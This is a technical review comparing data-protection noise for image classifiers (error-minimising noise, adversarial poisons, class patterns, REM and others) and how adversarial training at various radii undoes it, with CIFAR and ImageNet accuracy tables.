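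Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, plotted training loss and test accuracy for a ResNet-18 under standard and adversarial training, on clean and error-minimising data. In standard training, the loss was much lower on the noisy data than on clean data, and they judged it close enough to zero that the images could no longer drive updates. In adversarial training, the inner step raised the loss again and test accuracy recovered.

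Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean and on error-minimising CIFAR-10 data, varying the training radius and recording the training loss. The noise lowered the loss less under adversarial training than under standard training. As the radius grew, the loss curves for noisy data approached those for clean data until the two coincided, at which point the noise no longer made the images easier to fit. This is good evidence that adversarial training removes the advantage of learning the noise. The curves don't show which features the network uses instead, but the return of accuracy on clean images indicates that it uses features of the photographs.

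The adversarial search must be able to change the shortcut enough to make it unreliable. The group that built the dataset of stacked digit and photograph images tried adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but VGG-16 still scored only 51.6% when they randomised the digits. A change of 0.3 cannot erase a bright stroke on a black background, so the digits remained reliable during training. Tao and colleagues instead let the search change the digit half of the image without limit and kept the photograph fixed. Accuracy with randomised digits rose to 91.2%.

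A linear score over 3,072 pixel values with equal weights $w$ shows why random changes have much less effect than adversarial ones. Moving every value by $r$ against its weight shifts the score by $3{,}072\,rw$. Moving each value by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$ typically shifts it by $rw\sqrt{3{,}072/3}=32\,rw$, which is 96 times less. Tao and colleagues tested random noise as a control on six kinds of protective noise on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including the one described earlier. Training with random noise raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about two points or less on five of them. On the sixth, in which every image of a class carried the same random pattern, accuracy rose from 10.12% to 27.56%. Adversarial training brought all six to between 82% and 87%.

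The control's six types of noise did not include error-minimising noise. The most similar was the noise from the fixed network, where random perturbations raised accuracy from 61.35% to 63.36% and adversarial training raised it to 86.74%. The control supports the general point that the trainer needs a worst-case search, but it does not measure this for error-minimising noise itself.

### Two sweeps of the training radius

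The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy, in percent, after training on images with error-minimising noise of up to 8/255. A dash marks a radius that the group did not report.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 13.20 | 24.17 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
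| 1/255 | 22.08 | – | 71.47 | 74.88 |
| 2/255 | 71.43 | 52.81 | 68.49 | 71.74 |
| 3/255 | 87.71 | – | 65.66 | 66.90 |
| 4/255 | 88.62 | 84.29 | 63.43 | 63.40 |
| 6/255 | – | 85.42 | – | – |
| 8/255 | – | 84.57 | – | – |

Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues recovered almost none of the lost accuracy at a radius of 1/255, most of it at 2/255 and nearly all of it at 3/255. At 4/255, training on the noisy data gave an accuracy less than one point below that of clean data at the same radius. Four other networks trained at 4/255 ended between 0.5 and 1.2 points below their own results on clean data. On the two datasets with 100 classes, accuracy rose from about chance to within 1.5 points of the clean-data result at the smallest radius they tried. It then declined as the radius grew, because a larger radius lowers accuracy on any data and there was hardly any noise effect left to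 remove.

The rerun by Zhu and colleagues also shows accuracy recovering, but more slowly. At a training radius of 4/255, the noise still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points relative to clean data. The gap shrank to about half a point only at 8/255, where the training radius equals the noise radius.

At 2/255, the two studies' accuracies on noisy images differ by almost 19 points. The noise is a more likely cause than the training methods, which were probably too similar to explain the gap. Fu and colleagues trained for about 102 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after roughly 41 and 82, while Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 and cut it after 40 and 80. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their accuracies at 2, 4 and 8/255 agree to within half a point. Fu and colleagues wrote their own implementation of error-minimising noise. Zhu and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 to craft the noise and a limit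 of 8/255, but the length of crafting and the number of noise steps could easily have differed.

Neither group's noise is simply stronger. Fu and colleagues' noise lowered accuracy more under standard training (13.20% against 24.17%) but was easier to remove at 2/255. One guess is that noise fitted more tightly to its crafting model lowers accuracy further when undisturbed but fails sooner when perturbed. The standard-training figures come from different schedules, which makes the comparison at radius zero less clean. Accuracy also climbs so steeply between 1/255 and 3/255 that a modest difference in the noise could greatly change the result at 2/255.

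Later papers add less independent confirmation than they seem to. Dang and colleagues list 88.62% for ResNet-18 at 4/255, the same figure as Fu and colleagues, so it is probably the same measurement. The same is probably true of Zhu and colleagues' 1.26% on the ImageNet subset.

### Recovery with most of the noise out of reach

Cancelling the noise cannot fully explain why accuracy returns. At a training radius of 1/255, the search can remove at most one eighth of an 8/255 change, yet that was enough to restore accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. In one sweep on CIFAR-10, removing at most three eighths was nearly enough.

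Fu and colleagues also tried limiting the Euclidean length of the training perturbations on CIFAR-10. With a radius of 100/255 (about 0.39), accuracy was 82.55% on error-minimising data and 89.91% on clean data. Noise that uses the full 8/255 in every colour channel of every pixel has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than four times that radius. They state a protection radius of 16/255 for this test, which would double the length.

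The amount of noise left after the search does not fully explain the damage. When Fu and colleagues trained at 4/255 on noise with a protection radius of 16/255, at least 12/255 of a full-sized change remained and accuracy was 41.95%. When they trained at 1/255 on noise of 8/255, only 7/255 remained, yet accuracy was 22.08%. The ratio of the two radii does not fully explain the damage either. The next table compares results at equal ratios and gives the number of points by which accuracy on noisy data fell short of accuracy on clean data at the same training radius.

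| Training radius ÷ protection radius | CIFAR-10, noise 8/255 | CIFAR-10, noise 16/255 | CIFAR-100, noise 8/255 | CIFAR-100, noise 16/255 | ImageNet subset, noise 8/255 | ImageNet subset, noise 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1/4 | 20.9 | 47.6 | 0.4 | 28.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 3/8 | 3.2 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

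Accuracy depends on more than the ratio of the training radius to the protection radius, since the two columns for each dataset differ. On CIFAR-10, when the training radius is half the protection radius, the smaller noise lowers accuracy by less than one point and the larger noise by 20. If the noise doubles on this dataset, the training radius must more than double to keep the same accuracy.

One conjecture for why a small radius can be enough is that the loss rises steeply a short distance from the noisy image. The protector lowers the loss only at that image, and the objective doesn't require it to stay low nearby. If it does rise steeply, the trainer only has to leave a narrow region and need not get back to the clean image. The diagnosis by Fu and colleagues, that error-minimising noise fails to keep the adversarial loss low, fits this idea.

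The toy problem suggests a second mechanism. The best robust linear classifier ignores a feature when its *average* shift across a class is no larger than the training radius, however large the shift on individual images. Error-minimising noise differs from image to image. Suppose that at some pixel it is $+8/255$ on 62.5% of the frogs and $-8/255$ on the other 37.5%. The average is $8/255\times(0.625-0.375)=2/255$, so at a training radius of 2/255 the classifier ignores that pixel, although each change is four times as large. Many such weak pixels together could still make the classes easy to separate under standard training. A deep network can combine pixels in ways that a linear one cannot, so the calculation shows only that recovery at a quarter of the protection radius is possible in principle.

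It may also be enough for the trainer to make the noise less useful than the image features, without removing it. An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests this. Training at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 gave 71.43% accuracy when every image carried noise. When they left a fifth of the images clean, accuracy was 91.14%, compared with 83.37% for training on the clean fifth alone. The noisy images thus added nearly eight points, whereas they added about two and a half in Huang and colleagues' standard training on a similar mixture. The noise on those images was as strong as before, but it no longer predicted the labels of the whole training set, and a small radius was then enough for the model to learn from the image features.

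The same idea could explain why doubling the noise requires more than doubling the training radius to restore accuracy. A larger radius also removes useful image features, as the falling accuracy on clean data shows. Noise of 16/255 at a training radius of 8/255 therefore competes with weaker features than noise of 8/255 does at 4/255.

Another explanation, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, is that the noise reduces the mutual information between a network's internal representations of clean images and of their noisy copies, which is roughly how well one representation predicts the other. For error-minimising noise, they estimated this at 0.640 under standard training and 0.631 under adversarial training at 8/255, so it did not rise when accuracy went from 24.17% to 84.57%. The shortfall relative to random noise narrowed from 0.035 to 0.021, a modest change next to the 60-point gain in accuracy.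 These estimates are rough, but they give little reason to think that restored mutual information explains the recovery.

### Why the datasets differ

The difference between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results is the hardest part of the sweep to explain. Fu and colleagues crafted the noise for both with the same model, number of rounds and step size, and both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same dimensions. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, with a tenth as many images in each. The protector has to fit a hundred distinguishable patterns into the same noise budget, which may leave them closer together and easier to disrupt. The patterns are still distinct enough to reduce accuracy to 1.60% under standard training, so any such weakness appears only when the trainer perturbs the images.

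The number of classes cannot explain all of the difference, because the ImageNet subset also has 100 and behaves differently when the noise is larger. With noise of 16/255 and a training radius of 2/255, accuracy was 5.21% on CIFAR-100 and 70.94% on the ImageNet subset. The subset's images are larger, with 150,528 values each instead of 3,072. Crafting was also shorter. The protector ran 3,000 rounds of 128 images on about 130,000 photographs, so it used each one about three times, compared with 13 times on CIFAR. Noise from such a short run could be more fragile. Crafting for longer on the same photographs would test that, and repeating the sweep on ten of CIFAR-100's classes would help separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images per class.

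## Class patterns, adversarial poisons and other shortcuts: how large a radius each takes to remove

Besides adding error-minimising noise, a protector can plant a shortcut by adding the same random pattern to every image of a class, giving images the features of a wrong class, or generating noise from a formula. Each of these methods can reduce a network's accuracy to near chance under standard training, but they differ greatly in the adversarial training radius needed to undo them. Training at a quarter of the protection radius makes some of them harmless but leaves others almost as damaging as before.

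### One pattern for a whole class

The simplest protection adds one random pattern per class to every image of that class, and it needs no crafting model. Tao and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 0.1 minutes, compared with 38.5 minutes for noise that pushes each image towards another class. They used a Euclidean protection radius of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value if spread evenly. The random patterns cut VGG-16's clean accuracy from 93.0% to 11.6%.

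The same experiment tested four kinds of noise computed from a VGG-16 trained on clean images. The noise was either adversarial, which pushes images towards another class, or helpful, which reinforces their own class. The group computed each type both per image and as one pattern per class. They also trained ResNet-18 at radii from 0 to 0.8 to see which radius worked best. The table gives VGG-16 accuracies in percent.

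| Noise (Euclidean radius 0.5) | Standard training | Adversarial training at 0.5 | Best training radius (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, per image | 38.7 | 86.0 | about 0.25 |
| Helpful, per image | 72.9 | 89.2 | about 0.25 |
| Adversarial, one per class | 19.1 | 88.1 | about 0.4 |
| Helpful, one per class | 19.4 | 88.0 | about 0.4 |
| Random, one per class | 11.6 | 87.7 | about 0.1 undoes most of the damage |

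The best radius is the one that gives the highest clean accuracy, so it balances removing the noise against the accuracy that adversarial training loses. It is half the protection radius for per-image noise and 80% of it for the class-wide versions. That makes sense if the trainer mainly has to overcome the part of the noise that images of a class share, because per-image changes partly cancel when averaged over a class and so leave a smaller shared part than a class-wide pattern.

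The random patterns don't fit this explanation. All images of a class share the whole pattern, yet a radius of 0.1 is nearly enough to remove it. Two random patterns of length 0.5 are almost at right angles, so they lie about 0.71 apart, and a search of radius 0.1 cannot reach the midpoint between them.

Perhaps the network detects only part of each pattern. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and little in others, such as fine pixel-to-pixel texture, where a faint pattern stands out. Suppose the network relies on the 4% of directions in which photographs vary least. A random pattern spreads evenly over all directions, so the part of it in those 4% has length $0.5\times\sqrt{0.04}=0.1$. A search of radius 0.1 could cancel that part, and natural variation would hide much of the rest. The 4% was chosen to match the result, so the calculation shows only that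 the explanation is possible. The class-wide patterns computed from a trained network would be harder to remove because they follow features that networks already use.

The patterns' effect also depends on the network. Tao and colleagues found that the random patterns failed against DenseNet-121, another image-recognition network, and suggested that it is less biased towards such simple features.

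### Removing a pattern without a radius

A trainer can also estimate a class-wide pattern and subtract it. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noisy images, which gave one weight vector per class. They then removed each image's component in the span of those ten vectors. An image $x$ becomes $x-QQ^\top x$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. This removes 10 of the image's 3,072 dimensions. The trainer then uses standard training on the resulting images.

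With random class patterns of up to 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 10.03% accuracy after standard training, 86.36% after adversarial training at 8/255 and 90.37% after this projection. The projection also worked better than adversarial training on a class-wide version of error-minimising noise (89.98% against 85.56%). It failed on noise that varies in a more complicated way between images, such as adversarial poisons, where accuracy reached only 14.74%.

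The projection is especially useful against the one-pixel shortcut, which exceeds the usual noise limit. The protector changes the same single pixel in every image of a class, by any amount. Adversarial training at 8/255 left ResNet-18 at 11.77% accuracy, slightly below standard training (15.35%), because a change of 8/255 cannot hide a pixel that differs by far more. The projection raised accuracy to 87.94%.

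### Adversarial poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, start from an ordinary attack on a trained network. They train a crafting model on clean images, freeze its parameters $\theta^*$ and compute the noise in one of two ways:

$$\text{untargeted: }\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad \text{targeted: }\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),g(y_i)\big).$$

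The untargeted adversarial poison moves each image away from its class in whatever direction raises the loss most. The targeted version moves all images of a class towards the same wrong class $g(y)$. On CIFAR-10, $g(y)$ was the label three places after $y$, so cats moved towards frogs and frogs towards trucks. With a protection radius of 8/255 and 250 search steps per image, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell to 6.25% for the untargeted version and 7.25% for the targeted one, both below the 10% expected from guessing.

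Accuracy can fall below guessing because the network learns useful features with the wrong labels. If images labelled "cat" contain frog features, the network later classifies clean frogs as cats. The group checked this by comparing errors, and the trained network confused the same pairs of classes as the crafting model. When they relabelled the poisoned images with the crafting model's predictions, clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to about 79%, although most of those labels would look wrong to a person. As a control, they trained a network on photographs of house numbers labelled by the crafting model. It reached only about 30% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain came from features in the poisoned images.

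A network trained on adversarial poisons learns a great deal, whereas error-minimising noise is meant to leave it nothing to learn. ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training images but classified only 6.16% of the clean originals correctly. The clean original of a training image is therefore a nearby image with a high loss, which is what the inner step of adversarial training looks for. Adversarial training on targeted poisons restored accuracy to 83.01%, while blurring, adding random noise and several ways of mixing or cutting images all left it below 16%.

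The crafting model also matters. When Fowl and colleagues computed the noise from an adversarially trained model, ResNet-18 still reached 81.79% accuracy. Such a model relies less on non-robust features, so its noise contains few of the features that an ordinary network would learn.

The targeted version is also more dependable. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, untargeted noise of 8/255 lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while targeted noise lowered it to 1.45%. The group suggest that untargeted noise pushes many classes towards the same few wrong ones, so its features do not distinguish the classes and the network ignores them. The strength of untargeted noise also varied with its random starting point, and their published figures come from one of the better runs.

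### Four more recipes

The remaining four methods approach the protector's problem in other ways. Neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA) address the main obstacle directly, which is that the protector cannot easily calculate how a change to the training images will affect the finished model. For an extremely wide network trained on squared error, theory supplies a formula. After training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$ on images $X$ with labels $Y$, the outputs on new images $X'$ are approximately

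$$f_t(X')\approx K(X',X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta t K(X,X)}\big)\,Y.$$

The neural tangent kernel $K$ measures how much a training step on one image changes the output on another. The protector replaces $X$ with the noisy images and adjusts the noise by gradient steps to make the predictions on clean images worse, without having to train a network.

Autoregressive (AR) noise requires neither a crafting model nor optimisation. Each class has a rule for computing a pixel's noise from its neighbours, and the rule starts from different random values for each image. In a simple example with two classes and a single row of pixels, each value is the negative of the one to its left in class A and a copy of it in class B. A row of class A is then $+1,-1,+1,-1$ or $-1,+1,-1,+1$, and a row of class B is all $+1$ or all $-1$. No weighted sum of the pixels separates the two classes, because each class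 contains the negative of each of its rows. But a filter that adds neighbouring pixels gives 0 everywhere in class A and $\pm2$ in class B. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 are built from small filters like this.

Results from Zhu and colleagues fit this account. Autoregressive noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 17.41%, but a three-layer fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters, scored 62.02%, about the same as with clean images.

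Transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) are meant to work on networks trained with or without labels. Zhu and colleagues tested a version that uses SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image. When the trainer also used SimCLR, accuracy was 91.71% on clean data, 89.54% with error-minimising noise and 56.32% with TUE.

Game-theoretic unlearnable examples (GUE) is a method that models the protector and the trainer as players in a Stackelberg game, in which the protector commits first and the trainer chooses the best reply.

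### How much accuracy returns at 2/255 and 4/255

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each kind of noise at several radii. They state a protection radius of 8/255, but the published autoregressive (AR) method limits the noise to a Euclidean length of 1, which is about 4.6/255 per value when spread evenly. If they kept that limit, the noise in the AR row is weaker than in the others. The last column gives the share of noise patterns that a linear model learned to classify correctly from the noise alone.

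| Noise | Standard training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Linear model on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 85.10 | – |
| Autoregressive (AR) | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 84.54 | 42.09 |
| Transferable (TUE) | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 84.10 | 100.0 |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 84.22 | 99.94 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 84.57 | 99.32 |
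| Adversarial poisons | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 82.70 | 86.53 |
| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 84.37 | 98.92 |

With adversarial training at 2/255, a quarter of the stated protection radius, AR and TUE have no effect beyond the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. GUE still holds accuracy near its standard-training level at 2/255 and lowers it by almost 19 points at 4/255. At 8/255, every method ends within two and a half points of clean data. Accuracy after standard training does not predict this order. TUE, GUE and adversarial poisons all reduce ResNet-18 to between 11% and 12% under standard training, but at 2/255 they leave it at 91.70%, 17.66% and 22.48%, respectively.

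A simple calculation helps explain why autoregressive noise is fragile. Suppose a filter covers nine pixels with equal weights $w$. A perturbation of size $r$ per pixel, chosen against the filter, moves its output by $9rw$. Noise of typical size $a$ from another class moves it by only about $3aw$ if the signs are unrelated. A radius of about $a/3$ would therefore be enough to imitate the wrong class, or roughly 1.5/255 when $a$ is 4.6/255. This is only a rough estimate, because real filters have unequal weights and also respond to the photograph.

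### Why two groups disagree about adversarial poisons

Published results conflict most on adversarial poisons. In the table, they still work at a radius of 2/255, holding accuracy to 22.48%. Fu and colleagues found that they failed at 1/255, where ResNet-18 reached 92.16%, less than two points below its accuracy with clean data at that radius. Both results come from similar training methods, so differences in the poisons are the most likely cause.

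Fu and colleagues used the targeted version. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but the 86.53% in the table's last column suggests it was the untargeted one. In the linear test by Yu and colleagues, untargeted noise had the lowest score, 91.5%, while targeted noise scored 100%, as it also did for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The inference rests on one number, and the groups did not fit their linear models in exactly the same way. Targeted noise gives every cat the same kind of frog feature, and a small radius may be able to disrupt such a uniform signal more easily than a varied one.

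The number of search steps used to craft the noise may also have contributed. In the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 16.53% accuracy on untargeted noise made with 50 steps and 6.25% on noise made with 250, so fewer steps gave weaker noise. Differences in training methods may also matter, since the two groups' results for error-minimising noise differ in the same direction, though by far less. Making both versions of the poison with the same crafting model and training on them at 1/255 and 2/255 would settle most of this.

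### Whether linear separability predicts the order

The best evidence for the shortcut account is that most protective noise is almost linearly separable, and that noise Yu and colleagues designed only to be separable works just as well.

To make the noise, they drew random points around the corners of a hypercube, with one corner for each class, so that a flat boundary divides any two classes. They enlarged each coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the result to a Euclidean length of about 1.3. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached 13.54% test accuracy, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. The blocks were necessary because standard training randomly shifts and flips the images, which breaks up fine detail. When every pixel had its own coordinate, test accuracy stayed high. Separable noise therefore also has to survive these random changes.

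Recent work by Liu and colleagues takes the idea further by using only linear classifiers to craft the noise. They train a linear classifier on clean images, then search for noise within 8/255 that makes the classifier's prediction close to uniform once added to a photograph, but that lets the classifier identify the label when it sees the noise alone. The second aim gets 90% of the weight. The search takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. ResNet-18 trained on the protected CIFAR-10 images reached 12.77% accuracy, compared with 92.11% when trained on clean data. They also report that networks trained on this and other protective noise behave more like linear models, and propose this as the common mechanism.

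Linear separability can therefore be enough to make noise effective, but autoregressive noise shows that it isn't necessary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to this noise and reached 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images. The noise still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. A two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise, and they suggest that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable".

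Separability is also a poor predictor of the radius. Across the six methods in the table, the rank correlation between the linear model's score on the noise and the accuracy at 2/255 is only 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without autoregressive noise it rises to 0.9, which would mean that more separable noise is easier to remove. But four of the five remaining scores lie between 98.9% and 100%, so tiny differences decide their ranks. If the linear model is given the noisy images instead of the noise alone, the correlation for the same five methods is only 0.3.

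Separability measures whether a boundary exists, but the radius needed to remove a shortcut depends on how far the examples lie from that boundary. Suppose the noise adds $m$ to every value in one class and subtracts $m$ in the other. A linear model separates the two classes perfectly whether $m$ is 0.1/255 or 8/255. But a training radius of 0.1/255 removes the first signal, while removing the second takes a radius of 8/255. Measuring this distance on noisy images, in the same norm as the trainer's search, would better test whether the shortcut account can predict the radius needed.

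The order more closely matches how much each kind of noise harms a simple network. When Zhu and colleagues trained the three-layer fully connected network on each kind, its accuracy was 16.97% with GUE, 28.54% with error-minimising noise, 44.81% with NTGA, 56.55% with TUE and 62.02% with AR. ResNet-18's accuracy at 2/255 rises in the same order. Noise that also harms the simple network may be harder to remove because it does not depend on the fine local patterns that filters detect. Adversarial poisons are the exception, since they hardly affect the fully connected network (61.03%) but withstand adversarial training at 2/255. This explanation is a hypothesis to test on other noise, because the pattern covers only six methods and was noticed after the fact.

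### What the last layer hides

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether a network trained on protected images learns only the noise, as the shortcut account is sometimes taken to mean. They trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images for 60 epochs and saved a copy after each one. In each copy, they froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer, which turns their features into class scores, on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only the noise, accuracy should have been no better than with an untrained network, whose random features gave 35.97%.

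The best copy reached 69.99% with adversarial poisons, 66.79% with random class patterns, 58.73% with autoregressive noise and 57.12% with NTGA. Error-minimising noise reached only 39.56%, and its class-wide version reached 34.09%, slightly below the untrained network. With adversarial poisons, the features kept improving throughout training, even while the full network's accuracy fell below chance. This fits Fowl and colleagues' explanation that the features are real and only their connection to the labels is wrong. With autoregressive noise and random patterns, useful features appeared in the first few epochs and further training destroyed them.

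The outcome also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, every kind of noise left features at least seven points better than random ones, but with VGG-16, autoregressive noise left features barely better than random.

Retraining the last layer is a poor way to get around the protection. It needs clean images, and Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% by training a network from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report the best of 60 saved copies, chosen by test accuracy, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. The experiment is more useful as a check on the theory. For several methods, much of the damage is in how the network uses its features, so low test accuracy does not prove that the network learned nothing about the photographs.

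The features that survive poisoning also don't determine the radius needed to remove the poison. Adversarial poisons leave the most useful features of any method tested this way, but in experiments by Zhu and colleagues they withstand adversarial training at a radius of 2/255, which completely removes autoregressive noise.

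## Noise built to withstand a smaller training radius

Adversarial training undoes error-minimising noise because the protector lowers the loss only at the released image, and the trainer finds nearby images with higher loss. Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimising noise (REM) to withstand adversarial training by lowering the highest loss near the released image. REM keeps accuracy low at training radii that defeat ordinary error-minimising noise, but only up to a limit.

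### Three nested steps

The protector again trains a crafting model $f_\theta$, now with a third optimisation inside the other two:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_p}\ \max_{\|\delta'_i\|\le r_c}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The innermost step simulates the trainer by starting from the protected image $x_i+\delta_i$ and searching for the change $\delta'_i$, of size at most the crafting radius $r_c$, that raises the loss most. The middle step adjusts the protector's noise $\delta_i$ to lower this worst-case loss. The outer step updates the crafting model on the worst-case copies, which amounts to adversarial training on the protected data.

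The inner maximum has no formula to differentiate directly, so Fu and colleagues run the ten-step search, hold the change it finds fixed, and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the protector's noise at that point.

The protector also averages over image transformations so that the noise survives the random flips and shifts of ordinary training. For each noise step on CIFAR-10, the protector draws five randomly transformed versions of the protected image, runs the worst-case search on each, and averages the five gradients.

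REM takes much more computation than ordinary error-minimising noise, which needs 11 gradient computations per round, ten for the noise and one for the model. REM needs $10\times5\times11=550$ for the noise and 11 for the model, 51 times as many in total. The measured times on CIFAR-10 were 0.4 hours for ordinary noise and 22.6 hours for REM.

### Why the crafting radius must be the smaller one

Fu and colleagues require $r_p>r_c$ because the cancellation argument also applies inside the crafting procedure. If $r_p\le r_c$, the innermost search can undo any noise the protector picks. The crafting loss is then at least as high as the crafting model's loss on clean images, so no noise can make the images easier to learn than the clean ones.

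Fu and colleagues conclude that noise made with $r_p\le r_c$ could not suppress anything learnable, even under standard training. The inequality does not establish this, because it limits how low the crafting loss can go but does not limit the harm to a different model whose trainer uses a smaller radius or none.

### What REM withstands

The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with a protection radius of 8/255. Each column on the right is for a separate batch of REM noise with its own crafting radius.

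| Training radius | Clean data | Crafted at 0 | Crafted at 1/255 | Crafted at 2/255 | Crafted at 3/255 | Crafted at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 15.18 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 27.20 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 75.42 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 88.08 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 89.15 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

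Noise crafted with a radius of 4/255 held accuracy to 30.69% at a training radius of 2/255 and 48.16% at 4/255, where ordinary error-minimising noise had stopped working. Noise crafted with a radius of 2/255 gave better protection at a training radius of 2/255 (25.41%), but accuracy rose to 75.14% at 4/255. The protector therefore has to guess the trainer's radius. Guessing too high weakens the protection, and guessing too low removes almost all of it.

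REM also works on the datasets where ordinary error-minimising noise failed at the smallest training radius. When the crafting and training radii were both 4/255, accuracy was 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and 41.66% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 64.50% and 66.62% on clean data.

The averaging step was essential. When Fu and colleagues left it out at a crafting radius of 4/255, accuracy at a training radius of 2/255 rose from 30.69% to 91.76%, within a percentage point of accuracy on clean data. They attribute this to the noise being fragile under flips and shifts. But their trainers flip and shift images in every experiment, and under standard training the noise without averaging still kept accuracy down to 18.55%, lower than with averaging. The noise failed only when these transformations were combined with adversarial training. Averaging alone does not help much either, since the results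 for a crafting radius of zero look like those for ordinary error-minimising noise.

Trainers can also combine adversarial training with blurring. With noise of 16/255, crafted to withstand a training radius of 8/255, adversarial training at that radius reached 36.37% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 68.70% when the trainer first replaced every pixel with the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. On clean training images, the blur lowered accuracy by ten points, to 74.74%.

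### Other networks

Fu and colleagues crafted their noise on ResNet-18 and then trained other networks on it, with all radii as before and a training radius of 4/255. ResNet-50 reached 40.65% accuracy and a wide ResNet 48.39%, so the noise transfers well within that family. VGG-16 reached 65.23%. The noise failed on DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48%, against 83.27% on clean data. They suspect this is because DenseNet-121 learns less from clean data under adversarial training than the other networks do.

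A later experiment points to the crafting model instead. In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues crafted REM noise on four networks and trained five networks on each batch. Noise crafted on DenseNet-121 lowered that network's accuracy to 60.51%, but was less effective on ResNet-18 (69.62%) than noise crafted on ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 is therefore vulnerable to REM, though less so than the ResNets, if the protector crafts on a similar network. In practice, protectors do not know which network the trainer will use, so the average over all five is a more useful measure. Crafting on ResNet-50 gave the lowest average (51.61%).

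### When only part of the data carries the noise

The figures so far are for training sets in which every image carries noise. Fu and colleagues also added noise to only 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. The useful comparison is again with training on the clean 20% alone.

At a training radius of 2/255, adding the protected images to the clean fifth of the training set did not improve accuracy, which was 82.98% with them and 83.37% without. At 4/255, adding them raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%. A fully clean training set gives 89.51% at that radius, so the protected images provided 86% of the gain their clean originals would have. The same noise had held accuracy to 48.16% at that radius when it covered every image.

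An owner who cannot protect the whole dataset therefore gains little from REM against a trainer who uses a radius of 4/255. Later methods do somewhat better in the same test, where models trained on a mixture of clean and protected images reach about 85% accuracy, but the protected images still add more than half the accuracy that clean versions would have added.

### What makes REM work

REM uses the worst-case change twice, when the protector adjusts the noise and when they update the crafting model. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed it from each step in turn. All accuracies below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a training radius of 4/255.

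| Worst-case change used in | Accuracy (%) | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps (REM) | 46.72 | 22 hours |
| Noise step only | 88.28 | 15 hours |
| Model update only | 37.90 | 6 hours |
| Model update, with random changes in the noise step (SEM) | 30.26 | 6 hours |

REM's protection disappears if the crafting model is not adversarially trained, but improves if the worst-case change is removed from the noise step. Liu and colleagues conclude that REM works because the crafting model is robust, and that preparing the noise itself for a worst-case change is harmful.

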